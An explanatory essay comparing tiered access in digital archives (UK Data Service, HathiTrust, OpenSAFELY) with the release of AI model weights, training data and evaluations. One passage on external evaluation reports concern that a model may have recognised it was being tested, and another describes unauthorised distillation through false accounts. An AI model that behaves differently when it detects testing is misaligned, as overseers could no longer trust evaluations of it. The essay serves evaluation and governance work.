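# Tiered access to AI model weights and training data: what the licensing of digital archives can teach

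## What is being compared, and where did the comparison come from?

Tiered access means sharing material under conditions of varying strictness, rather than publishing or withholding all of it. Many digital archives put some of their holdings on the open web, lend others to people who identify themselves and accept terms, and let researchers use the most sensitive records only inside a supervised computer system. An access tier is a class of material or users with its own set of conditions. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a comparable choice about what they make, and since 2019 they have tried a range of arrangements between full publication and secrecy. Whether archives can guide them depends first on what the companies would be sharing, which needs to be specified more precisely than "an AI model".

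### Three assets, one model

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model. A training corpus is the text, images or other data that the model learns from. Evaluation data are the questions, tasks and answers that people use to measure what a model can do. A fixed, standard set of them is called a benchmark.

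In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its language model R1 for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists R1 as an example of an open-weight model, a category in which developers publish the weights but not the training code or datasets. An outsider can therefore run R1, retrain it and pass on the altered version, but cannot look up which books and web pages it learned from.

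The evaluation data are a separate matter. R1 drew attention because it scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 model on a number of benchmarks. If the benchmark questions were in R1's training corpus, its scores would be too high, a problem called data contamination. Outsiders cannot check for this directly without seeing the corpus.

People often call such models "open source", which blurs these distinctions. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" because the usual release leaves out the training pipeline and the data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that no single scale from closed to open can describe an AI system, since its data, code, weights and documentation each have their own scale. This makes AI systems easier to compare with archives, which also grade their holdings piece by piece.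 A developer could reasonably put the three assets of one model in three different tiers.

### How a hybrid archive restricts use

A hybrid archive is a digital archive that holds open, restricted and closed material under one set of access rules. One example is the UK Data Service, a British repository that sorts its social-science data into three tiers. The shared rules are as necessary as the mix of material. A developer that gives away one model and sells the use of another has the mix, but it may have no rule, known in advance, for deciding which tier its next model belongs in. The industry as a whole has no such rule, and Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that there was still no consensus on how to manage the risks of open weights.

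One way an archive can restrict its material is to license it. To download a copy, the user gives a name and accepts terms, which may forbid sharing the copy or using it commercially. If the user breaks the terms, the archive can refuse further service or sue, but the copy still works.

Technical barriers, such as passwords, limits on the number of requests and encryption, make a forbidden act harder whatever the user has promised. Some protect only briefly. A login page stops strangers from downloading a file, but once an approved user has it, only the licence restricts what they do with it.

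In a secure environment, people work on restricted records in a supervised computer system and take out only what staff have checked. The closest equivalent in AI is hosted access, in which people use a model through its owner's servers without receiving the weights. However, a visitor to a secure environment reads the records directly, while a chatbot user sees only the model's answers. Some safety research requires examining the weights themselves, so ordinary hosted access gives those researchers less than an archive gives its visitors.

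### What machine learning took from archives

In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) urged machine learning researchers to learn from archivists, but about a different problem, how to collect data. They observed that language and image researchers tended to take whatever was available on the web and ask few questions about where it came from or whom it might harm. Archivists had debated such questions for decades and had built institutions around their answers.

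On consent, Jo and Gebru pointed to community archives, where a group builds and owns the collection of records about itself. Their main example was Mukurtu, a system for managing digital collections that lets indigenous communities upload their own material, flag what is sensitive and state who may see, use and circulate it. They suggested that projects that collect data from volunteers for machine learning could give contributors the same options.

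Jo and Gebru also recommended consortia. Careful handling of data takes staff and infrastructure that small institutions cannot afford alone. Libraries had long shared such costs, and one international body counted more than 170 library consortia in 2003. Jo and Gebru acknowledged complaints about consortia, including bureaucracy, delay and the extra influence of members who could pay more.

Jo and Gebru also borrowed codes of conduct from archives. Most archivists are full-time professionals, and some associations can expel members who breach the code. That gives an archivist some grounds to refuse when an employer wants to cut corners. Jo and Gebru also borrowed mission statements, which set out in advance what a collection is for, and written records of what curators took in or threw out.

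Jo and Gebru tried these ideas on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Its training corpus, WebText, consisted of about 8 million documents gathered by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights but withheld WebText, an early case of the split that R1 shows. Jo and Gebru therefore had to suppose that the corpus was public in order to discuss how others might add to it.

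Jo and Gebru conceded several differences between archives and machine-learning datasets. The datasets tend to be much larger, and full-time curators and thorough records become expensive at that scale. Companies pay for many of the datasets and have a motive to keep them proprietary, whereas archives exist to preserve a heritage for later readers. They also conceded that selective collecting gives power to whoever selects, and that archives may not have found a foolproof way to enforce their own ethics.

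They did not address who should receive a trained model's weights. Of everything they borrowed, Mukurtu is the most relevant to access. It works because contributors can state a preference when they deposit material, whereas a corpus scraped from the web involves no deposit at which anyone could do so.

### Structured access and the release gradient

The debate about releasing models grew out of worries about misuse. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms. It kept the successor, GPT-3, on its own servers. Approved users could reach it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

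Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, supplied a theory for the GPT-3 arrangement. He argued that a model is both information (a file that people can inspect, copy and share) and a tool (which writes text or sorts images). Publishing a model gives people both. Structured access lets them use the tool but withholds the information they would need to rebuild or change it. The developer therefore needs use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing the use controls.

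Shevlane argues that publishing part of the information and withholding the dangerous part works for facts but not for know-how. A hospital can disclose some medical details and keep others private. With a technology that can be used for both good and harm, there is "no sweet spot": users know either too little to do anything with it or enough to do whatever they like. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output and published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not run the chatbot as published, but those who found a substitute for the code online had a fully working version. He adds that information, once disclosed, cannot be taken back and is easy to pass on.

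Shevlane's argument poses a problem for the archival comparison, although he was not writing about archives. Much of what an archive closes is factual, such as a name or a diagnosis, and staff can often black it out and release the rest. Shevlane's distinction puts weights in a different category. But his argument is a much stronger objection to redaction and licensed copies than to secure environments, which rest on the same idea as structured access. He did not discuss licences beyond saying that developers could use them alongside his methods.

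Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, put the options in order. Her gradient has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and code. Towards the open end outsiders can audit and study more, and the developer controls less. (Staged release is an odd member of the series, since it is a timetable that can pass through the other levels.)

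In her scheme, selecting users is a separate decision, and she doubted that it works well for downloads because researchers share things within their circles and a developer cannot see every file that someone forwards. She still thought selection was worth having as an obstacle. A staged release can also end early, as when the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI began offering the image generator as a hosted service.

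Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Release* that knowing a system's release level is not enough to tell who can use it. They distinguish release, which determines whether a component is available, from access, which depends on whether people can afford to run it (resourcing), have the skill and interfaces to work with it (technical usability), and can get something useful from it, for instance in their own language (utility). DeepSeek v3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, is free to download, but running it on one's own machines took eight Nvidia H200 processors, which cost at least $256,000, not including servers. A closed model with a good chat page can easily reach more people than a downloadable model that needs such hardware.

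Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, also says in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, that an open licence does not put a system within reach of people who lack the hardware and expertise. The cost of hardware also limits misuse. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Archives have no close equivalent, since almost anyone with a computer can read a document in the open tier. But it would be unwise to treat the cost of hardware as an access rule, because nobody set it as one and compressed versions of a model lower it. The smallest versions of R1 run on a personal computer.

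### Where the two lines meet

Solaiman and colleagues briefly mention the Five Safes, a framework for managing researchers' access to sensitive data. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, makes a more direct link. It proposes that only credentialed researchers be allowed to download frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but offer a clear scientific benefit. It names two biomedical repositories as templates, UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health data. It also proposes sandboxes, where people can work with a model without access to the raw weights. These proposals roughly amount to a licensed download and something close to a secure environment. However, the paper makes the comparison with the repositories in a single sentence and does not ask there whether rules made for genetic records would hold for weights.

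Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers: open models of limited capability for learning, registration and usage terms for much of research and development, and recorded access for vetted organisations at the frontier. An archivist would find the layout familiar, but Toh and Jain present it as a step beyond release gradients, structured access and staged release. If the two fields did reach similar layouts independently, that is some evidence that the layout is useful, but little evidence that the archival rules would carry over in detail. No single work seems to set out the whole comparison between archival tiers and model weights, so readers have to assemble it from works like these.

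The comparison turns on five properties of the thing shared:

- An archive can end a user's access to a secure environment at any time, but nobody can recall weights, or any other file, once copies sit on other people's machines.
- An archivist can close one folder and lend the rest of the box, while it is much less clear that a developer can separate a dangerous ability from the weights that hold it.
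- The sensitivity of a personal record usually fades as the people in it die, whereas the marginal risk of a set of weights, meaning what their release adds to what people can already do with available tools, may fall as better models spread or rise as new uses come to light.
- A diary keeps its value after a thousand readers, but a test question loses much of its value once models have trained on the answer.
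- A leaked health record hurts first of all the person it describes, who may have agreed to its deposit, and misused weights can hurt strangers who never agreed to anything.

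## How do archives grade access to their holdings?

The UK Data Service, whose three tiers are described above, held almost 10,000 datasets and had 54,427 registered users at the time of its *Annual Report 2024–25*. It owns none of the data. Government departments, research institutes and others deposit the files and set the terms, and the service maintains and distributes them. On one of its deposit forms, the owner ticks a tier for the collection being deposited, so grading begins with a decision about that particular collection.

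### From open licence to secure environment

In *Access levels and conditions*, the UK Data Service divides its holdings into open, safeguarded and controlled data. Safeguarded data can be downloaded under a licence. Owners can add requirements to the basic licence, so the safeguarded tier has four levels, and the whole system has six sets of conditions.

| Conditions | What the user signs | What the user receives | Who approves |
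|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | Nothing | A copy | Nobody |
| End User Licence | The licence, once, on registering | A copy | Nobody, after registration |
| Special conditions | The licence and the owner's extra terms | A copy | Nobody, once the user accepts |
| Depositor's permission | The licence and an application | A copy | The depositor |
| Special Licence | The licence, an application and a further agreement | A more detailed copy, for use at a named site | The depositor or a nominee |
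| Controlled | The licence, a project application and a Secure Access User Agreement, which the user's institution countersigns | A login to a secure environment, and checked results | The data owner or a nominee |

Open data are either totals that describe no individual, anonymised records, or records whose subjects agreed to publication. An open licence can still set conditions, such as a ban on commercial use, but the archive does not know who the users are.

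The UK Data Service's *End User Licence Agreement* (2023) is a contract with the University of Essex under English law. The user promises not to try to identify any person or household in the data, or to claim to have done so. The user may share copies only with other registered users, and needs permission for commercial use. When the access period ends, the user must destroy every copy, including any dataset derived from the original. Most safeguarded files require only this agreement.

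The UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) applies the same licence to AI tools. Users need written permission to upload a data collection to an online tool, because the vendor might keep the files or train a model on them. They do not need this permission for a program that runs entirely on their own machine, if they follow the rest of the licence.

Some owners may add a further condition that the user accepts with a click, for instance that the owner must approve any publication. Or they may ask what each applicant plans to do with the data and decide case by case. Students below doctoral level can apply for files that need this kind of permission, according to the UK Data Service's *Which categories of data are most suitable for me?*, although some depositors do not accept undergraduates.

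The Special Licence covers files that are still anonymised but more detailed, often because they place people in smaller areas. On the UK Data Service's *Special Licence* form (2021), applicants name everyone on their team, and each member fills in a separate form. Applicants also give the address where they will keep and use the data, and explain why a less detailed version would not do. They may store the files only on their institution's equipment, with a screen lock that comes on after at most fifteen minutes. At the end, they sign a declaration that they have destroyed everything. The archive has the right to inspect the premises.

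Nobody receives a copy of controlled data, most of which legally count as personal data. Researchers must take a training course, pass a test, gain accreditation and show that their project will benefit the public. Staff screen each application before the data owner decides whether to approve it. Approved researchers then work in SecureLab, the service's secure environment, which records what they do and prevents them from downloading, copying or printing anything. Two trained staff members check the results before releasing them.

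Fewer people can also apply at the stricter access levels. Commercial projects can use End User Licence files but nothing stricter. Doctoral students can apply for controlled data only jointly with their supervisors, who must also take the training. With a few exceptions, controlled data are open only to researchers who are in the UK and belong to a UK organisation that accepts legal responsibility for them (Kyritsis, 2026, *How to access linked data at the UK Data Service*).

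### One household survey in three tiers

The Annual Population Survey, a household survey from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), exists in several of these forms. Suppose one respondent is a 58-year-old farrier in rural Wales.

A published table that counts her among thousands of self-employed people in Wales can go in the open tier. Researchers who make such a table from a licensed file must merge or suppress any cell that counts only one or two people. The service advises a minimum of ten people per cell when they publish several tables from the same source, since a reader might subtract one table from another and uncover a small group.

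The licensed file has a row for her, without her name and with only a broad location. Someone with a private database of Welsh tradespeople might still match her age and occupation to the row and learn the rest of her answers. In *Types of data access*, the UK Data Service gives this kind of linkage as the reason such files are safeguarded rather than open.

The most detailed version is a controlled file. In July 2026, the UK Data Service (2026) announced a three-year pooled dataset from the survey and a Secure Access version that covers 2004 to 2025. Controlled files omit names, but many give postcodes or grid references. A rural postcode may cover only a few houses, so a resident's age and trade would probably be enough to identify them. Researchers need this detail to measure, for example, how a factory closure affects the people who live nearby.

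Access tiers therefore apply to versions of the survey rather than to the survey as a whole, and applicants should take the least detailed version that will answer their question. A less detailed version can sometimes be in the open tier. For example, the UK Data Service's *Latest data collections and new editions* (2026) lists an open teaching dataset from the Labour Force Survey, another ONS household survey.

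### The Five Safes

The Five Safes framework, which the service uses for its controlled data, breaks a decision about access into five questions:

- **Projects:** is the proposed use lawful, ethical and sensible?
- **People:** can the archive trust the users to handle the data properly?
- **Data:** how much could the file itself give away about someone?
- **Settings:** does the place where people work on the data limit misuse and mistakes?
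- **Outputs:** could anyone identify a person from the results?

An archive has to judge the five together. Kyritsis, who manages the service's data access team, writes them as a sum whose total is "safe use". Nobody has put numbers into that sum, so archives still have to judge how much a researcher's training makes up for the risk of including a postcode in the data.

The farrier's survey shows how an archive can offset weaker protection in one area with stronger protection in another. The licensed file does well on the data question because someone has removed or blurred the identifying details, so the archive can let users work on their own laptops and check their own outputs. For the controlled file, which does badly on the data question, the archive requires trained people, approved projects and a supervised setting, and has staff check the outputs.

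Whether a licensed file counts as anonymous depends partly on who holds it. The UK Data Service's *Safeguarded access* defines data as effectively anonymised when both the treatment of the file and the licence make identification a remote possibility. By that definition, the same file might no longer qualify if someone put it on the open web.

With the owner's permission, researchers in SecureLab can join several ONS business datasets through common reference numbers, which can make the combined file detailed enough to identify a company. The service accepts this risk inside SecureLab but rejects any output that would identify the company.

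There are limits to such offsetting. A professor with a spotless record and an excellent project still cannot take the postcodes home, because the service never supplies personal data as a licensed download. It will not release controlled data to any other environment either. The people question also extends to the archive's own employees: according to the UK Data Archive's *Information security*, staff who handle very sensitive information undergo a Disclosure Scotland check, which looks for criminal records. (The UK Data Archive is the lead partner in the service.)

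### Grounds for closing an item

Privacy explains most of the restrictions at the UK Data Service, but archives also close material for other reasons, including copyright. The service warns users not to put even a blank questionnaire, which contains no personal details, into an unapproved AI tool, because doing so could damage the owner's copyright. Libraries of scanned books, such as HathiTrust, have to assess copyright volume by volume.

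Donors may also set their own terms. Some data owners at the UK Data Service limit a dataset to universities, and others limit one to certain countries. *Trusted data for research*, the service's annual report for 2022–23, describes how His Majesty's Inspectorate of Prisons, which has surveyed more than 100,000 prisoners in England and Wales since 2000, chose the Special Licence when it first made the answers available to the service's users. A donor of private papers might close a single box of letters for thirty years and open the rest of the collection immediately.

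Mukurtu, the system for indigenous collections that Jo and Gebru recommended to machine learning researchers, grades access by community custom. A community defines groups, such as the members of a family, the women or the elders, and assigns each photograph, recording or document to one or more of them. If an item belongs to two groups, the community can decide whether a viewer must be a member of both or only one. Two members of the same family may therefore see different parts of the same collection.

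Many recordings of indigenous communities are in museums and libraries that those communities do not run. The organisation Local Contexts offers Traditional Knowledge Labels, which a community can attach to an item's record in the institution's catalogue. One label marks material that only women should see, and another marks material that people should use only at certain times of year. The labels describe the custom but do not block access, so they depend on the institution's willingness to respect them.

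The training, accreditation and good project that SecureLab requires would not help a researcher here, because access depends on belonging to a particular family, which an outsider cannot arrange. The Five Safes include no question about family membership, although an archivist could perhaps fit it under people.

All four grounds for restriction apply to particular items. An archivist can identify and restrict the row that describes the farrier, the questionnaire that someone owns, the box that the donor closed or the song that belongs to one family, without restricting the items beside it.

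### How the tiers perform

Most people who use the service never use anything more restricted than the licensed download. In 2022–23 users obtained datasets from its main curated collection 81,166 times, and 73,963 of these (91 per cent) were safeguarded. Open and controlled data each made up less than 5 per cent. These figures measure use rather than holdings, and they understate the open tier because the service counts census data, much of which is open, separately. SecureLab had 756 users in March 2023, about 1.6 per cent of the service's registered users, and released 458 outputs that year.

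The wait grows with the sensitivity of the data. The UK Data Service's *Application turnaround times* estimates about three to four months for controlled data if applicants prepare well and nobody asks for changes. The service's average waits have since fallen well below that. Access to Special Licence files and the two kinds of controlled data took an average of 50 to 131 days in 2023–24, depending on the route, and 14 to 57 days a year later. The service put the overall reduction at 64 per cent.

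The service attributes the improvement to long-term changes in its systems and ways of working. For projects using ONS and other official data, for example, it obtained authority to approve some extensions and new team members itself, and such requests now take three working days. This suggests that much of the old delay was spent waiting for someone else's decision, and that an archive can shorten the delay without dropping any checks.

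The Smart Energy Research Lab (SERL) offers data from household energy meters through SecureLab. SERL (2023) estimated that its project application took two to three hours to fill in and six to eight weeks to assess. Ethical approval from the applicant's own institution took another three hours of work and three to four weeks of waiting.

Published times can also leave out part of the wait. At the Ministry of Justice, a panel of staff makes a recommendation and a board chaired by the chief statistician decides. The ministry expects to answer within one to three months, but it counts only from when its staff consider the application ready for the panel. The figure would exclude any earlier correspondence about missing documents, even if it lasted months.

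Users complain most about repetition. The Royal Statistical Society's *Case Study E* describes a policy researcher who must reapply each time a dataset is updated, even when the planned analysis is the same, and who may wait months to examine a government proposal. The UK Data Service requires people who already have restricted data to apply again before using it for a new purpose. Repeat applications are needed because archives approve projects as well as people, so an archive could not remove them entirely without giving up one of the five safes.

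The longest delays arise when a project needs records from several owners. IJPDS (2026), a journal of population data science, reports that the team behind a study called LAUNCHES filled in 39 forms, paid £55,650 for access and waited two and a half years for the data. The researchers expected it to be easier to reuse the data for a second study, CHAMPION, but they had to fill in 44 forms, wait nearly two years for the first approvals and another 18 months for new or updated datasets, and pay a further £24,456. Renewals and amendments to the two studies then took 167 more forms. The UK Data Service did not handle these applications, and they are probably far from typical, but they show how much paperwork, time and money a system of separate approvals can require.

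There is much less evidence about breaches. The UK Data Service publishes a policy with examples of non-compliance and the penalties for each, but counts of actual cases seem to be scarce. A low count would also be hard to interpret, because the archive might never learn that someone had kept a licensed download after the deadline. It relies largely on users to report themselves and each other, as the licence requires, whereas in SecureLab staff can review a record of everything a user did. The long record of licensed lending shows that owners are content to keep depositing data, but this is weaker evidence than a record of few breaches would be.

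### The five safes and model weights

For model weights, the people and settings questions carry over best, because a developer can vet applicants and can keep the weights on its own machines while outsiders work with them. The projects question carries over in part. A developer can ask what an applicant intends to do, but the same weights might be used to translate letters or to write malware, whereas a survey file is useful for only a limited range of questions. The outputs question is harder to apply, because staff can check a table against a minimum cell size but have no comparably simple rule for deciding whether generated code is dangerous. The data question carries over least, since developers have no established way to treat weights that is comparable to removing names and postcodes from a survey. This is a problem above all for the licensed download, the tier that archives like the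 UK Data Service use most, because archives hand out copies only of files they have already made fairly harmless.

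## Can outsiders work with restricted material without receiving a copy?

HathiTrust, a repository shared by research libraries, holds more than 19 million scanned volumes, according to Authors Alliance (2026), a writers' group that works with it. *Safe Open Science for Restricted Data* (2019), by Plale, Dickson and colleagues, who built HathiTrust's secure environment, reports that copyright covered over 60 per cent of the collection. Removing a few details, as a survey archive does, would not make a novel safe to lend, because copyright protects the text that researchers want to study. Model weights pose a similar problem.

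### Research without reading

HathiTrust lets researchers analyse restricted books by computer without reading them. The HathiTrust Research Center's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* (2017) calls this non-consumptive research. The term covers computational analysis of one or more volumes, but not research in which someone reads or displays "substantial portions" of a restricted volume to understand its expressive content. It comes from a proposed settlement of the lawsuit over Google's book scanning, and the libraries kept using it after the settlement failed.

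A substantial portion is any part that could substitute for access to the book's expression, because of its length or quality. The policy sets no word or page limit, and facts do not count. It would therefore allow a list of every town in a detective novel, but presumably not the chapter that reveals the murderer. Researchers judge for themselves whether their kind of research is fair use, the exception in American copyright law on which the policy relies, but the centre can refuse to release their results.

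The simplest of the policy's three routes is a set of web tools. Researchers choose a list of volumes, run a ready-made program on it and see only the results. In 2025 these programs could analyse 17 million volumes, according to the HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC data access*.

Researchers can also download word counts for 18.7 million volumes without an account. For each page, the dataset lists the words, their parts of speech and how often each occurs, but not their order. Researchers can use this to trace when "lighthouse" became a common word, but not to study how novelists build sentences.

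For questions that need the full text, the centre built the Data Capsule.

### A session in the Data Capsule

A capsule was a virtual machine, a simulated computer that ran on the centre's servers and appeared as a desktop in a window on the researcher's screen. Plale and colleagues chose this design because they could not predict which tools people would want, and one directory listed 913 tools for text analysis alone. One team, for example, measured features such as sentence length and the frequency of male and female pronouns to find out whether writers from the Iowa Writers' Workshop shared a style.

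The HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Tutorials* set out the steps of such a project:

1. The researcher registered, described the project and the expected results on a form, and chose the machine's memory and processing power. Anyone could analyse books in the public domain. For books in copyright, the researcher had to belong to a HathiTrust member institution, and staff reviewed the request.
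2. The capsule started in maintenance mode, with an ordinary internet connection. The researcher could install software and bring in other data but could not reach the restricted books.
3. The researcher switched to secure mode, which cut off general network access and opened a connection to the books. Copying and pasting between the capsule and the researcher's own computer did not work.
4. The researcher loaded the chosen volumes with a single command and ran the analysis.
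5. The researcher saved the results in a storage area that was available only in secure mode. The system deleted anything else from the secure session when the capsule changed modes.
6. The researcher asked the centre to release the results. If they passed review, the centre emailed a download link.

The HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Specifications and Usage Guide* required reviewers to block any file that contained scanned text or page images, as well as encrypted and binary files, which would include most trained models. Staff held results larger than one megabyte, about as much plain text as a long novel, until they had talked to the researcher. An older help page from the center allowed up to 48 hours for the inspection.

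None of this stopped a researcher from reading a book on the screen. Plale and colleagues acknowledged that software could not fully enforce the rule of "no eyeballs on texts" without hampering legitimate work. Researchers sometimes had to look at a passage to see why a program had misread it, and the policy allowed this. The centre therefore also checked who its users were and had them sign an agreement. Under the HathiTrust Research Center's *Data Capsule Terms of Use*, users accepted that staff might review what they did inside the capsule.

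The builders assumed that users meant well but that their capsules might contain malicious software. They also knew that two capsules on the same physical server, one in each mode, might pass data to each other. Using separate servers for the two modes would have fully fixed this, but HathiTrust was relying on routine scans at the time.

The service was never large. Plale and colleagues counted 160 people working with 181 capsules. In its *HTRC Transition FAQ*, HathiTrust explained that many member libraries had rarely used the HathiTrust Research Center, and that it would stop funding the centre at the end of 2026. The centre's *2026 HTRC Transition Guide* gave 30 September 2026 as the last day for capsules. Apart from the centre's ready-made tools and word counts, capsules had been the only way to analyse HathiTrust's copyrighted books by computer. When it announced the change, HathiTrust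 had not decided whether to offer a similar service.

A newer project may fill some of the gap. Cohen (2026), in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books*, announced a five-year, $5 million grant to HathiTrust and two partners, partly to supply text from books for noncommercial research and specialised language models. In the meantime, researchers who depended on capsules, unlike those who hold a licensed download, have access only as long as someone pays for the servers and staff. The same is true of anyone who studies a model on its developer's machines.

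### Sending code to the data

OpenSAFELY, a system for research on the records of general practitioners (GPs) in England, goes further than the capsule because its users never see the restricted material. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built it. An earlier plan to copy GP records into a central database had caused such alarm that 3 million people opted out, according to the Bennett Institute (2025). As with detailed survey files, removing names would not have hidden who the patients were.

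Researchers using OpenSAFELY write their code on their own computers and test it on dummy data, which have the same structure as the real records but describe no real people. When the code works, they submit it, and OpenSAFELY runs it on the real records in the data centres that already hold them. The researchers then view tables and graphs in an area called Airlock.

To take anything out, researchers fill in a form that explains each file and any steps they have taken to protect patients. Two trained checkers mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and both must approve it before it leaves. The checkers cannot see the raw records either. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most checks take under 30 minutes and most requests take under seven days.

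OpenSAFELY also logs every run publicly and requires researchers to publish their code, so patients can find out what researchers did with their records as well as who had permission to use them.

However, researchers cannot browse the records for something unexpected or look up an unusual case that has distorted an average. The Bennett Institute considers this partly a benefit, because it discourages people from adjusting an analysis after seeing the data. That argument is good when researchers are testing a hypothesis, but weaker for exploratory work, where they do not yet know what to look for. Like the capsule, OpenSAFELY depends on continued funding. As of January 2026, research access to the records held by Optum, one of its two main data suppliers, was closed until Optum and NHS England agreed on who would pay.

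### What outsiders can do with a hosted model

Outsiders can also work with a model's weights without receiving them, and the arrangements vary in how much they reveal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The deeper levels let outsiders see or alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. (The weights stay the same from one text to the next.)

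| Access | What the outsider can do | What this helps to find out | What might leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries (black-box) | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with safety filters off | Whether the model gives dangerous help when asked | The answers |
| Hosted fine-tuning (grey-box) | Train the model further on new data, on the owner's servers | What a determined user could get out of the model | Methods for bringing out harmful behaviour |
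| Some internals (grey-box) | See some activations, or the probability of each possible next word | How likely a rare answer is, without asking thousands of times | The model's size and design |
| Full internals (white-box) | Read and change activations, and choose what further training rewards | Whether the model has abilities or habits that no prompt revealed | Possibly the weights themselves |

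If a model does badly on questions about viruses, an evaluator may be unable to tell from its answers alone whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. The model's written reasoning may help settle this. Fine-tuning can show whether further training brings out more of the knowledge, which is important if the developer plans to let customers fine-tune the model or to release the weights.

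A developer can give evaluators white-box access without giving them a copy of the model. It can provide tools that examine the model on its own servers, or invite evaluators to its premises. Charnock and colleagues point to industries that already use reading rooms, escorts and temporary accounts for outside inspectors. These arrangements are the closest match to the Data Capsule, because visitors can examine the restricted material itself but cannot take it away.

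In practice, most outsiders have had much less access. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators could often only query a model, with little technical information and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses, but they seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

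Queries also left a question about Sonnet 4.5 open. The model rarely deceived anyone in the tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognised that it was being tested. More prompts would not easily settle the matter. Examining the model's activations might, because researchers have found internal patterns that they associate with honesty and lying, although such evidence is also hard to interpret.

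Some evaluators had better access. METR, an American non-profit, could read a model's written reasoning in an evaluation for OpenAI. OpenAI also assured METR that the evaluation's findings did not contradict the company's own results, but METR had to take this largely on trust. Outside formal evaluations, customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) favours developing services of this kind, because a developer can withdraw them if they prove dangerous.

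Evaluators less often receive the weights themselves. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that some get direct access for high-stakes tests, but that they tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its employees.

### Keeping secrets from both sides

Outsiders who work on a developer's servers may have secrets of their own to protect, a problem archives rarely face. An evaluator who sends test questions to a hosted model also sends them to its owner. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that most proposals for deeper access protect the developer's property and neglect the evaluator's. OpenSAFELY would not solve this problem, because it requires users to publish their code.

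Trask and colleagues tried to protect both a model's owner and its evaluator with a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. The processor also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The owner and evaluator each compare this fingerprint with the one they expect and send nothing if the two differ. If they match, the owner uploads the weights, the evaluator uploads the questions, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved. The evaluator receives overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

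In the pilot, published in November 2026, evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way. One set of private questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and another from Singapore's AI safety institute, which was interested in content that would be harmful in Singapore.

This went considerably further than a 2024 trial in which the British institute and Anthropic used an enclave to test a model on questions about biology. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) treated that trial as proof that a government body and an AI company could jointly control an evaluation. The proof was very limited, because the model was GPT-2, whose weights had been public for years, and the sample of questions had five rows.

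The newer pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that was no longer new, so it provides little evidence of how well enclaves would work with the largest systems. The protection also depends on the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer not conspiring against the user. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner in this pilot, so the evaluators relied mainly on the chipmakers for independence from Google.

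### When the answers are the product

The comparison with a capsule works well for evaluators. They may want to know, for example, how often a model helps with a cyberattack, and a table of scores is enough to show that. They can take the table out of the enclave without the weights or the questions, much as a researcher can take a count of pronouns out of HathiTrust without the novel.

Checking outputs before release works less well for customers. Someone who pays for a model to translate a contract wants the translation, and a developer that withheld it would have nothing to sell. A checker at OpenSAFELY may spend half an hour on a request, which is too slow for a service that answers within seconds. Developers can use automatic filters to look for dangerous content, but a harmless answer can still reveal something about the model.

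Enough answers from one model can train another to behave like it, a process called distillation. This clearly works when the model's owner does it. DeepSeek made the smaller versions of R1 by training existing open-weight models on answers from the full-sized one. An outsider who wants to do the same without permission doesn't need the weights, because an account gives access to the model's answers.

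OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese competitors, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, in some cases through many false accounts. Much of the evidence is in the companies' own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect, and both companies have a commercial interest in making the accusation. It is also hard to tell how much of a competitor's progress came from copied answers rather than its own research. But the accusations are plausible, given how well the method works when it is authorised.

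Distillation produces an inexact copy of the original model. The new model learns from the collected answers, so if they are all about programming, it will probably gain little of the original's medical knowledge. It may still be good enough to replace the original for the copier's purpose, and HathiTrust's policy is designed to prevent that kind of substitution.

HathiTrust's policy also addresses accumulation, allowing short excerpts only if nobody could combine them into a substantial portion of a book. A reviewer can check this by comparing the excerpts with the book's fixed text, but no one can say what portion of a model a million of its answers amount to.

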